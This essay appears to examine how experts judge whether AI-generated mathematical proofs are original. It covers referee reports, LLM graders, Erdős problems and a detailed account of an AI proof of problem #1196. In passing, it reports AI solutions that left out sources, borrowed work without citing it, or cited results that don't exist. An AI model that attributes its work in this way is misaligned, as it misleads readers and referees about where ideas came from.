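The referees of the UCLA and GPT-5.5 Pro solutions objected strongly to the missing references, mainly *Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure*, a paper by the logician Dan Turetsky. One referee called the omission a serious oversight "if the AI system was aware of" Turetsky's work, and thought this reasonably likely because the problem shares keywords with the paper's title.

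The shared keywords explain how a system could have found or recalled the paper, but they don't show that it did either. The similarity between the two solutions also means little, because GPT-5.5 Pro wrote one and was the base model for the other.

ProofCouncil's solution used ideas very similar to those of Slaman and Kalociński, but it almost certainly didn't copy them, because they had kept their solution private. In Problem 6, GPT-5.5 Pro also followed the same general strategy as an unpublished proof that its contributors considered rather novel. Solvers can evidently reach similar proofs independently, perhaps because a problem has few natural solutions or because the solvers know the same literature. A resemblance to Turetsky's paper therefore doesn't prove that the other two systems took their argument from it.

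A resemblance to an earlier proof is weaker evidence of borrowing if solvers who don't know that proof would often produce the same argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of capable solvers who know Turetsky's paper would use an argument like his, and so would 45% of those who don't. The resemblance then favours borrowing by a factor of only 2. The labels that match Schwartz's in Problem 2 are much stronger evidence. If a borrower would keep them 30% of the time and an independent solver would choose them 0.1% of the time, the match favours borrowing by a factor of 300.

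Better evidence about Problem 1 would have to come from outside the proofs. First Proof published the systems' logs, which might show that a system downloaded Turetsky's paper during the test. But a system that didn't download the paper could still have remembered it from training. Even finding the paper in the training data would show only that the model could have learned from it.

The judgement also depended on who the referees were. A panel that didn't know Turetsky's paper might have praised the same two proofs as original.

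### What the missing citations had in common

Faults with references extended beyond Problem 1. The referees found them in at least 24 of the 39 solutions, including at least 11 of the 17 that passed. Eleven of the 24 left out a relevant work. Another nine had a citation that was wrong, didn't support the claim or referred to something that doesn't exist, and four had both kinds of fault.

These faults aren't all evidence of borrowing, as Problem 9 shows. It concerns a family of whole numbers that come from algebra, and asks what objects each one counts, much as 10 counts the ways to choose two things from five. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution clearly used work by John Lentfer, one of the contributors, without citing it where it was needed. The UCLA harness seemed to have missed a paper that would have simplified its proof. Both solutions have the same entry in the table of faults, although the missing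 reference suggests borrowing in the first case and an overlooked paper in the second.

Problem 9 also shows that a proof can be partly new and partly borrowed. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and GPT-5.5 Po all gave correct answers, each different from the other two and from the contributors' own. Of the AI answers, the referees liked ProofCouncil's best, and they thought it simpler but more contrived than the contributors'. Its proof relied on results that it called "standard", although they come from recent papers. A grader could reasonably call the solution new because of its answer, or say that its method mostly combined existing results.

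The editors' summaries mention few disagreements about novelty, but they do mention some about how serious an error was, such as whether ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The referees may still have disagreed about novelty, because they commented on it in words rather than rating it on a scale. The clearest disagreement is over Problem 1, between its contributors and the referee who thought it easy for an expert on Turetsky's work.

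### Separate scores for attribution

In the third batch, in October 2026, about 30 referees again graded anonymous solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof reports that frontier models now cite the literature substantially better than before, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's 10. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

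The new score shows poor attribution, but the headline result of nine out of ten still counts only correctness. The attribution score also doesn't measure originality, since a system that adapts a published proof and cites it properly should score well, while one that independently arrives at a known argument may score badly for not mentioning the earlier work.

ProofCouncil, for example, outscored GPT-6 Astra, but it used Astra as a base model and spent far more on computation, $1,888 compared with $36. Some of the extra computation may have gone into finding references for arguments the model had already produced, which would raise the attribution score without changing where the ideas came from.

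### Language models as graders

Researchers can't convene thirty experts for every model test, so they also use automatic graders. Lean can check whether a formal proof is correct. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof can pass this check without contributing anything new. They treat the originality of a result and the record of how it was produced as separate questions that each need their own evidence.

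Most proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean can't check, so the usual automatic grader for them is another language model. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such graders agree with people. Five models wrote proofs for 272 reworded problems from university textbooks and exams. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some PhD-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

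The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the model graders.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of the experts' fails that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' partly because its mistakes cancel out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed (about 13% of all proofs) and failed 12.3% of those they had passed (about 8% of all proofs). It therefore disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five.

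Some of the mistakes were elementary. One proof broke off mid-word, just after a plan to prove both directions separately, and five of the model graders gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Another proof involved a map φ that preserves addition and multiplication. To show that φ leaves every rational number q unchanged, the proof assumed φ(q) = q. An expert gave it 0.5 because of this circular step, but all seven models gave it full marks. These graders date from early 2026 or before, so current models may well do better.

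*QEDBENCH* doesn't measure originality. Its problems have known solutions, and a model that recites one perfectly gets full marks. One of its two marking schemes limits one kind of retrieval by penalising a solver for using an advanced theorem without deriving it. The model graders gave nearly the same scores under this scheme. The average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the graders failed to enforce the restriction. They may be right, but the human experts graded only with the other scheme, so there is no human score to show how large the drop should have been.

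The paper also draws two conclusions about the solvers that are hard to reconcile. It describes them as mainly "retrieval engines" because they often relied on advanced theorems. It also says their success reflects genuine deduction rather than memorisation, because they passed 70.4% of the time on problems with solutions online and 69.3% on problems where a search found none. Both conclusions could be partly true if the models recalled theorems without having memorised whole solutions. But the similar pass rates are weak evidence against memorisation, since the problems came from published books and exams, and solutions that the search missed could still have been in the training data.

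Adding a score for originality wouldn't be enough to fix this. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their reference grades may exclude valid proofs that use an unusual approach. A grader that follows such a standard could therefore mark down the proofs most likely to contain a new idea.

### Precedents and blind grading

Howlett observed of the first batch that judging a proof's originality is even harder than judging its correctness. The mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a reason: "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." A referee can check a proof's correctness by following its steps. To judge its originality, the referee also has to know the existing work and decide how close a precedent has to be before the idea no longer counts as new. Two referees who know the same papers can still disagree about how close that is.

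Blind grading doesn't help with this, but it does stop referees from favouring a particular company or expecting more from a system because of its reputation. Having at least two independent referees makes it less likely that one person's mistake, or ignorance of a paper, decides the result. First Proof ran the systems itself in the second and third batches, so referees no longer had to wonder whether a mathematician had supplied the main idea.

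The referees still knew they were grading AI proofs, which could have made them more suspicious of borrowing or more easily impressed. First Proof could test for this by mixing in a few unpublished human proofs, edited into the same style, and asking the referees to rate the novelty of each proof.

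## Open problems that were already solved, and claims of novelty in bulk

Referees who know different papers can disagree about whether a proof has a precedent. Open problems can avoid this difficulty only if nobody has solved them, because a model can't have read a solution that doesn't exist. It is hard to be sure that nobody has, as OpenAI discovered in October 2025.

### What "open" means on a list

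The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began listing them on a website in early 2023, mainly for his own use. The list grew to more than a thousand problems, each marked as open or solved.

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the October episode began one evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was idly browsing the site. He and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, used GPT-5 to look for solutions. Sellke then accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described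 this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" in a post that is no longer online. Bloom called that a "dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that he hadn't known about.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused GPT-5 of regurgitating the answers as its own. That seems unfair, because GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and it was Weil who described the results as new.

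The word "open" had made the mistake easy. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Such a search can easily miss a solution that exists. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem #1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to #707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

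People who knew about the October episode made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem #333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

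### Sifting 700 problems

Earlier that December, a team led by Google DeepMind had spent a week running Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's AI verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, reduced the 700 responses to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down further. Specialists then examined the 27 most promising and consulted outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a solution was new.

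The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 responses, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a misreading or a faulty statement of the problem, which often made the problem trivial. The AI verifier had therefore passed about two flawed proofs for every technically correct one. It may also have rejected some correct ones, since nobody checked the 488 responses it ruled out.

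Feng and colleagues divide the 13 problems into four classes.

| Class | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia produced the first known solution | #652, #1051 |
| Partial solution | Aletheia produced the first known solution to one part | #654, #1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a solution, and people then found an earlier one | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
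| Literature identification | Aletheia found that a published solution existed | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

The paper's abstract gives different totals, with four "seemingly novel" solutions and nine found by identifying earlier work. The four combine the first two rows of the table, and the nine combine the last two. The abstract therefore counts two partial solutions as solved problems. It also describes the four rediscoveries as literature searches, although Aletheia wrote those proofs itself and people found the earlier proofs. Quanta Magazine repeats the simplified version, in which the team found forgotten solutions to nine problems.

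Totals from earlier stages of the project may also differ. The team once counted nine apparently new solutions, and it revised its results again after outside experts and then the public had seen them. Every reduction came from problems with the literature rather than from errors in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, since someone may still find more old solutions.

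Even the first solution to an open problem may contain little that is new. Problem #652 asks how few different distances the points of a large set in the plane can have to one another. Aletheia solved it by drawing circles around a few of the points so that every other point lay on several circles, then applying a known limit on how often points and circles can meet. The rest took a few lines of algebra. Aletheia recalled the limit incorrectly, with the wrong exponents, and cited a 1992 theorem that the team couldn't find. The argument still worked with the correct version, from a 1998 paper.

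Problem #1051 required more work. It concerns increasing whole numbers that grow at least as fast as repeated squaring, such as 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Multiply each number by the next and add up the reciprocals:

1/(4 × 16) + 1/(16 × 256) + 1/(256 × 65,536) + …

The total must be irrational. Suppose it equals a fraction p/q. If we remove the first two terms and multiply the remainder by q × 4 × 16 × 256, the result must be a positive whole number, because this product clears the denominators of p/q and the two removed terms. The remainder must therefore be at least 1/(q × 2¹⁴), but it is only about 1/2²⁴. After removing three terms, the two figures are 1/(q × 2³⁰) and about 1/2⁴⁸. The gap keeps growing, so whatever q is, the remainder eventually becomes smaller than the minimum it would need to be if the total were a fraction.

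Most of Aletheia's proof deals with sequences that grow less evenly. It shows that if the total were rational, the numbers would have to grow regularly, and the same comparison then gives a contradiction. Feng and colleagues found no earlier argument that directly inspired the proof, though looking at what remains of a series after its first terms is a classical idea. They think #1051 is the only one of the four that the right expert might not have solved easily.

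### Rediscovery or recall

Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four rediscoveries to make sure it hadn't taken the solutions directly from the earlier sources. This makes it unlikely that the system looked them up during the run, but it could have learned them in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

To rule out recall, evaluators would have to show that the training data contains neither the earlier solution nor anything close to it. Searching the data would be difficult, because a solution can be as hard to find as the 1981 remark about #1089.

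Aletheia disproved the conjecture in Problem #397 with a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one, working with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Someone then noticed that the problem is a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. Both models may well have trained on that question and its solution. If they did, their agreement isn't evidence that the counterexample is easy to find.

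Many other solutions from the same winter were similar to published work. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, says the GPT-5.2 Pro proofs he helped obtain for #205, #401, #728 and #729 closely follow earlier human arguments. Tao regarded #728 as a milestone because nobody could find the result in print, though similar results with similar proofs existed.

Erdős and Ronald Graham posed Problem #281 in 1980. In January 2026, Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro that used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Soon afterwards, a user of Bloom's site noticed that an obscure theorem by Rogers immediately reduces the problem to a 1936 result that Erdős had co-authored. Erdős apparently didn't know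 about Rogers' theorem when he posed the question.

The answer had therefore followed easily from published work for decades. But Tao found the model's proof "rather different" from the older one. A model recalling the older proof would probably have reproduced its main steps, so the difference is evidence against that kind of retrieval. The model could still have adapted some other argument.

The two catalogues of AI results treat #281 differently. Tao moved it out of the section of his list where he had first put it, while Feng and colleagues still count it as an autonomous resolution. The disagreement is understandable, because an argument can be new when the result is not, and vice versa. The solution to #281 followed from old work, but the model's route to it may have been new. Aletheia solved #652 with a short deduction from a known theorem, although nobody has found an earlier solution.

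Selective reporting makes retrieval look rarer than it is. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1% to 2% succeeded. A model that tries hundreds of problems will tend to solve those with an easy solution or one it has already seen. The solved problems are therefore more likely to involve retrieval than a random open problem would be. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

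### OpenAI's 372 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

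This was a far greater achievement than anything in the Aletheia study. Xiaolei Wu, a mathematician whose first response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that the group theory section covered almost all the major open problems in the field. That also makes hidden earlier solutions less likely, because a forgotten remark can settle a question few people care about, but specialists would have noticed a solution to one of their main problems.

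The papers had been checked to different degrees. About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the others "could have issues". It withdrew three papers for errors within a day of release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs.

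Readers have less evidence about where the ideas came from. OpenAI published its prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems. For the other 362, nobody outside the company can check whether a prompt named a useful paper or suggested a strategy. Even a prompt without any mathematics can affect the result. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was.

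Henry Wilton, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 gives a rough overall rate, but it doesn't show what distinguished the problems the model solved. If most of those could be solved with existing techniques, this would suggest that the model is good at reapplying known methods. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations in future releases, which would make borrowed techniques easier to spot.

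Roman Sauer recognised his own favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a layered object from ergodic theory. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended their work in another. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions.

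The model clearly hadn't invented the trick, but Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". He had built results himself by applying the same trick in unexpected places, and he was stunned to see a model do it. This is impressive reapplication, and it comes close to reframing if the wording of the two problems gave no hint of the trick, because the model then had to recognise that it could represent them in a form where the trick worked. Sauer's surprise suggests there was no obvious hint, at least for a human reader.

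### How original is the quasi-Riemann proof?

The most celebrated result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a strip where one coordinate, the real part, runs from 0 to 1. The Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude them only from a thin region along the edges that narrows further up the strip. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so the proof excludes a quarter of the strip. This is the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, and the proof has passed Lean's checks.

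Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". But Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much", followed by a question mark, on its originality. They note that the proof includes a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), but that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

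These judgements don't really conflict. Kontorovich and Santens were impressed that anyone could prove the result, while the dismissive verdict is about the method. Leech and colleagues also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who was talking about the result too when he said that nobody had imagined proving it without also getting the full Riemann hypothesis.

The model can't plausibly have retrieved a complete proof, because an earlier one would have been famous. But the two comparison methods were already in print, and the model presumably learned them there. Whether it reframed the problem depends on what it took to make them compatible. If the main obstacle was a long technical calculation, the proof is a remarkable reapplication of known methods. If the model first had to find a new way to describe the zeros or the primes, the proof is also a reframing. Specialists will have to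 work through the 199 pages to decide.

Readers who check a model's proof may well find precedents for its individual steps. The blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* says that clever arguments from language models often turn out to have them. It adds that much of human mathematics also consists of combining known ideas, so a precedent for each step doesn't settle how original the whole proof is.

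### Lean and the origin of a proof

Lean would accept a proof whether a model had invented it or copied it from a paper. In November 2025, participants in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) discussed an AI system's Lean proof of Erdős problem #124. Bloom confirmed that it correctly answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. Another participant still wanted to know what the most similar proofs in the training data looked like, which the Lean check couldn't show.

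Lean also can't check whether a formal statement captures the intended question. In May 2026, another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, with Lean proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those. For one of the others, the answer depended on the meaning of "density".

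Adamczewski and Bloom mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample in July 2026 and said that it was discovered using Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. A calculation can confirm that the counterexample works, but it can't show how much of the idea came from Alpöge, Claude or earlier mathematics.

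Running a model several times on the same problem can give some evidence about where its solution came from. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, chosen in advance for their difficulty and interest. In the main test, with one attempt at each conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while four other models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

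One of the five was problem #1, from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by using matrices to construct sets whose largest number is as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. While trying to understand the model's finished proof, Bloom changed its representation to lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural.

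Astra disproved #1 twice, with what seems to be the same argument both times. Its four proofs of #126, a question about the prime factors of sums, include three distinct arguments, and so do its six disproofs of #74, a question about colouring graphs. A model reciting a single memorised proof would be unlikely to vary it this much. The variety is still compatible with reapplication, because Astra could have combined known techniques in several ways, and it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers to draw on. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that they compared the arguments only superficially and mathematicians have yet to digest the proofs properly.

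## Erdős problem #1196: a standard function used in a new argument

On April 13, 2026, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro another of the Erdős problems. He didn't know its history and had no advanced training in mathematics, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Specialists had worked on the problem for years, and the model proved the conjecture by a route they had missed. The proof is one of the strongest candidates for a reframing among AI results. It is also unusually well documented, because mathematicians publicly analysed it, reran the model and extended the method.

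### Sets in which no number divides another

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is *primitive* if no member divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do the numbers with exactly three prime factors, such as 8, 12 and 30. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a, using natural logarithms. In 1935 he proved that no primitive set has a sum above a certain constant. In 2022 Jared Lichtman proved that the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set, about 1.64.

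In Problem #1196, posed in 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is at least x, the sum is at most 1 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as x grows. The 1 can't be lowered, because the sum for the numbers with exactly k prime factors approaches 1 as k increases. The best earlier bound, also Lichtman's, was about 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/log x.

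### A random walk through the divisors

*Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a tidied version of the proof. The proof relies on the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool for studying primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ over the divisors of n is log n, because each prime contributes its logarithm once for every time it appears in the factorisation of n.

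The numbers Λ(q)/log n therefore add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. From n, the walk moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and it continues in the same way until it reaches 1. A random process like this, in which the next step depends only on the current position, is a *Markov chain*. These are the possible first steps from 12:

| Divisor q | Λ(q) | Probability | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
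| 2 | log 2 | 0.28 | 6 |
| 3 | log 3 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 4 | log 2 | 0.28 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | – |

Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a single walk can't visit two members of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting the members therefore add up to at most 1, for any primitive set and any starting point. For the primitive set {4, 6}, for example, a walk from 12 visits 4 with probability 0.44 and 6 with probability 0.28. With the remaining probability of 0.28, it jumps from 12 to 3 and misses the set.

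To get from here to the bound, imagine a large number of walks with a total mass, arranged so that a mass of exactly 1/(n log n) passes through every number n from x up to some huge X. The mass that reaches n from a multiple nq is

1/(nq log nq) × Λ(q)/log(nq)

A 19th-century theorem by Franz Mertens shows that adding this up over all q gives a total very close to 1/(n log n), the mass we wanted at n. The weight 1/(n log n) is therefore almost preserved as the walks move down, a property called *near-invariance*. The total also never exceeds that mass, so new walks starting at n can supply whatever is missing, including the mass that would have come from numbers above X.

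Every walk starts at x or higher and ends at 1, so it drops below x exactly once. The total mass of the walks therefore equals the mass that drops below x. By the same theorem, each number n below x receives about 1/(n log x) from the numbers at or above x. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so the total mass is about log x ÷ log x, or 1.

For any primitive set of numbers between x and X, a mass of 1/(a log a) passes through each member a. No walk passes through two members, so the sum of these masses can't exceed the total mass, which is about 1. This bound doesn't depend on X, so it also holds for infinite sets.

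### Why removing the largest prime was not enough

Alexeev and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work, going back to Erdős's 1935 paper, implicitly used a different, deterministic chain that always divides by the largest prime factor. From 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1.

The difference is easiest to see when both chains run in reverse, upwards from 1. The von Mangoldt chain then visits a large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). These probabilities add up to at most 1 over a primitive set, which gives the conjecture. The older chain visits a with probability about 0.56/(a log P), where P is the largest prime factor of a. Since P can be as large as a, we know in general only that this probability is at least about 0.56/(a log a). The sum of 1/(a log a) over a primitive set is then at most 1/0.56, or about 1.78.

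More careful work with the same chain could not have closed this gap. The set {3, 12} isn't primitive, but the older chain never reaches 3 from 12, so the argument applies to this set as well. Lichtman had already shown that 1.78 is the true limit for the wider class of sets in which the chain from one member never reaches another. A proof of the conjecture therefore had to use a property of primitive sets that the largest prime factors don't capture.

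Lichtman reached 1.399 by also considering the second-largest prime factor. A comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, evidently by Lichtman, describes a long-standing idea of extending this to the k largest prime factors, which led to a complicated optimisation problem involving k-dimensional integrals. The von Mangoldt chain can remove any of a number's primes, so it accounts for all of them at once and avoids the integrals. The sets and weights are the same as before, but a different way of breaking up the numbers makes a short proof possible. This fits the definition of reframing well, at least as a description of the finished proof.

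### Whether the model used probability

Press reports disagree about what the model changed. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model abandoned Erdős's original probabilistic framing. But Erdős and his colleagues asked about a sum and didn't mention probability. Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) instead reports that earlier researchers had rephrased the problem in terms of probability and the model kept the original language. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports Kevin Barreto's view that the creative step was a Markov chain technique, which belongs to probability theory.

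Alexeev and colleagues write that the model's output suggested a method based on Markov chains. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, adds that the AI-assisted proofs contained the key innovation, but not quite in the paper's notation and framework. The probabilistic language matters less than the press reports imply, because the paper also gives a version of the proof without randomness, in which fixed amounts flow through a network of numbers.

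Participants on Bloom's page had a similar disagreement. One suggested that earlier researchers had moved the problem into a continuous setting, while the AI stayed with whole numbers. Another objected that Erdős's own argument was discrete. The first participant then offered a better distinction: the older arguments use a number's size and largest prime factor, while the new one uses all its prime factors.

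### Expert surprise and later results

Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture but got stuck. Tao told Scientific American that the people who worked on it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and described a kind of mental block. This resembles the water-jug experiment, in which people who had practised one method overlooked another.

But a mental block among experts is weak evidence about what the model did. If the model didn't share their habit of starting with the largest prime, it could have found the new route without giving up the old one. Experts would also be surprised by a proof the model had copied from a source they didn't know. With #281, an older route to the answer emerged only after Tao had praised the proof.

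The search for precedents has been more thorough this time. In their paper on the method, Lichtman, Tao and six coauthors describe it as apparently overlooked since 1935. On June 1, seven weeks after the model produced its proof, Bloom's page still credited GPT-5.4 Pro with the solution and mentioned no earlier one.

The method also turned out to be useful for other problems, with varying amounts of help from AI:

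| Result | Earlier status | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficiently dense set contains an infinite sequence in which each number divides the next, with many terms (#1217) | Open since 1966 | Proved in an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Among primitive sets of odd numbers with at least k prime factors, those with exactly k have the largest sum | Open | An early GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| No primitive set of even numbers has a larger sum than the set {2} | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
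| The primes have the largest sum of all (#164) | Proved by Lichtman | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted with a shorter proof, but people supplied the main ideas |

Przemek Chojecki then used similar methods with GPT-5.4 to answer #858, another question about sets with restricted divisibility. A comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858* says that this took a messy exchange with several instances of the model. Alexeev and colleagues couldn't extend the method to a related problem about real numbers, where "almost divides" replaces "divides", because there seems to be no suitable ordering for a chain to follow.

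These later results are good evidence that the method was new to this field. If specialists had known of it, they would probably have used it to settle the other conjecture from 1966 as well. The results are much weaker evidence of how the model found the method, since one recalled from another branch of mathematics could be just as productive.

Daniel Litt was more reserved than some, telling Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", which he hadn't thought of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Some of the enthusiasm comes from people with ties to OpenAI: Boris Alexeev gives the company as his affiliation, and Barreto said that he would soon join it. These ties are a reason to rely more on the later theorems than on the praise, though they don't cast doubt on the mathematics, which Lean has checked.

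### Ten more attempts

OpenAI published only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to a participant on Bloom's page who read it, the model proposed a random chain early on, tried other approaches and looked for counterexamples, then returned to chains with weights closer to those of the largest-prime method. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary, so the most important change of representation seems to have happened in reasoning that was not published.

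Another participant asked the model where the idea had come from. Its answers didn't identify the moment either, and an explanation a model produces afterwards would be weak evidence anyway.

Some participants suspected that the model had been lucky. The von Mangoldt chain has a natural weight that depends almost entirely on a number's size. A similar chain that removes one prime at a time seemed at first to have a messier weight that doesn't fit the problem, although a better weight may exist. One participant also pointed out that people had run models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly reported the successes. The participant proposed running the model on #1196 again, without internet access.

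Arb Research, a research consultancy, shared ten such runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the model was instructed not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof, after 38 to 67 minutes each. One of the other two stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a fault. The participant who examined the runs read them only quickly, but Alexeev and colleagues later called several of them proofs.

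Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the model's success. The differences between the runs are also evidence against a single memorised proof, as with Astra's varied proofs of #126. No run highlighted the von Mangoldt chain. Several used a closely related weight to reach a sharper inequality, and two built their chains from random waiting times attached to the prime factors.

Almost all of the runs used a random chain, many under the name "Lubell method", after David Lubell's short 1966 proof of a theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. The proof starts with the full set and removes its elements one at a time in random order. At most one of the sets along the way can belong to the family. For #1196, numbers replace the sets and division replaces the removal of elements.

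The most likely explanation is reapplication, in which GPT-5.4 Pro recognised a primitive set as another family of this kind, recalled Lubell's method and looked for probabilities that would fit. The wording of the problem hints fairly strongly at the first step, because "no member divides another" closely resembles "no set contains another".

It gives less of a hint about the probabilities, but a solver could calculate them. One participant tried to reconstruct the proof with a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model strongly favoured making the weights of the divisors of n add up to log n, because the sums would otherwise not simplify. Λ is the function that does this, and number theorists know the identity well.

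A person who had done all this would probably also get credit for reframing the problem. Lubell's method had been in print for 60 years, but the specialists had not found a way to use it here. It remains unclear, though, whether the model changed its representation of the problem or started with one that happened to work.

### What the prompt and the editors contributed

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the training data contained a closer precedent. With help from Gemini, a participant on Bloom's page connected the chains in Arb's runs to Richard Arratia's work on the prime factors of random numbers, and part of the construction to a 1968 probability paper. The participant thought linking the random numbers into a single divisibility chain was new. Neither Arratia's work nor the 1968 paper solves #1196, but some of the ingredients were available in more specialised forms than in a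 textbook.

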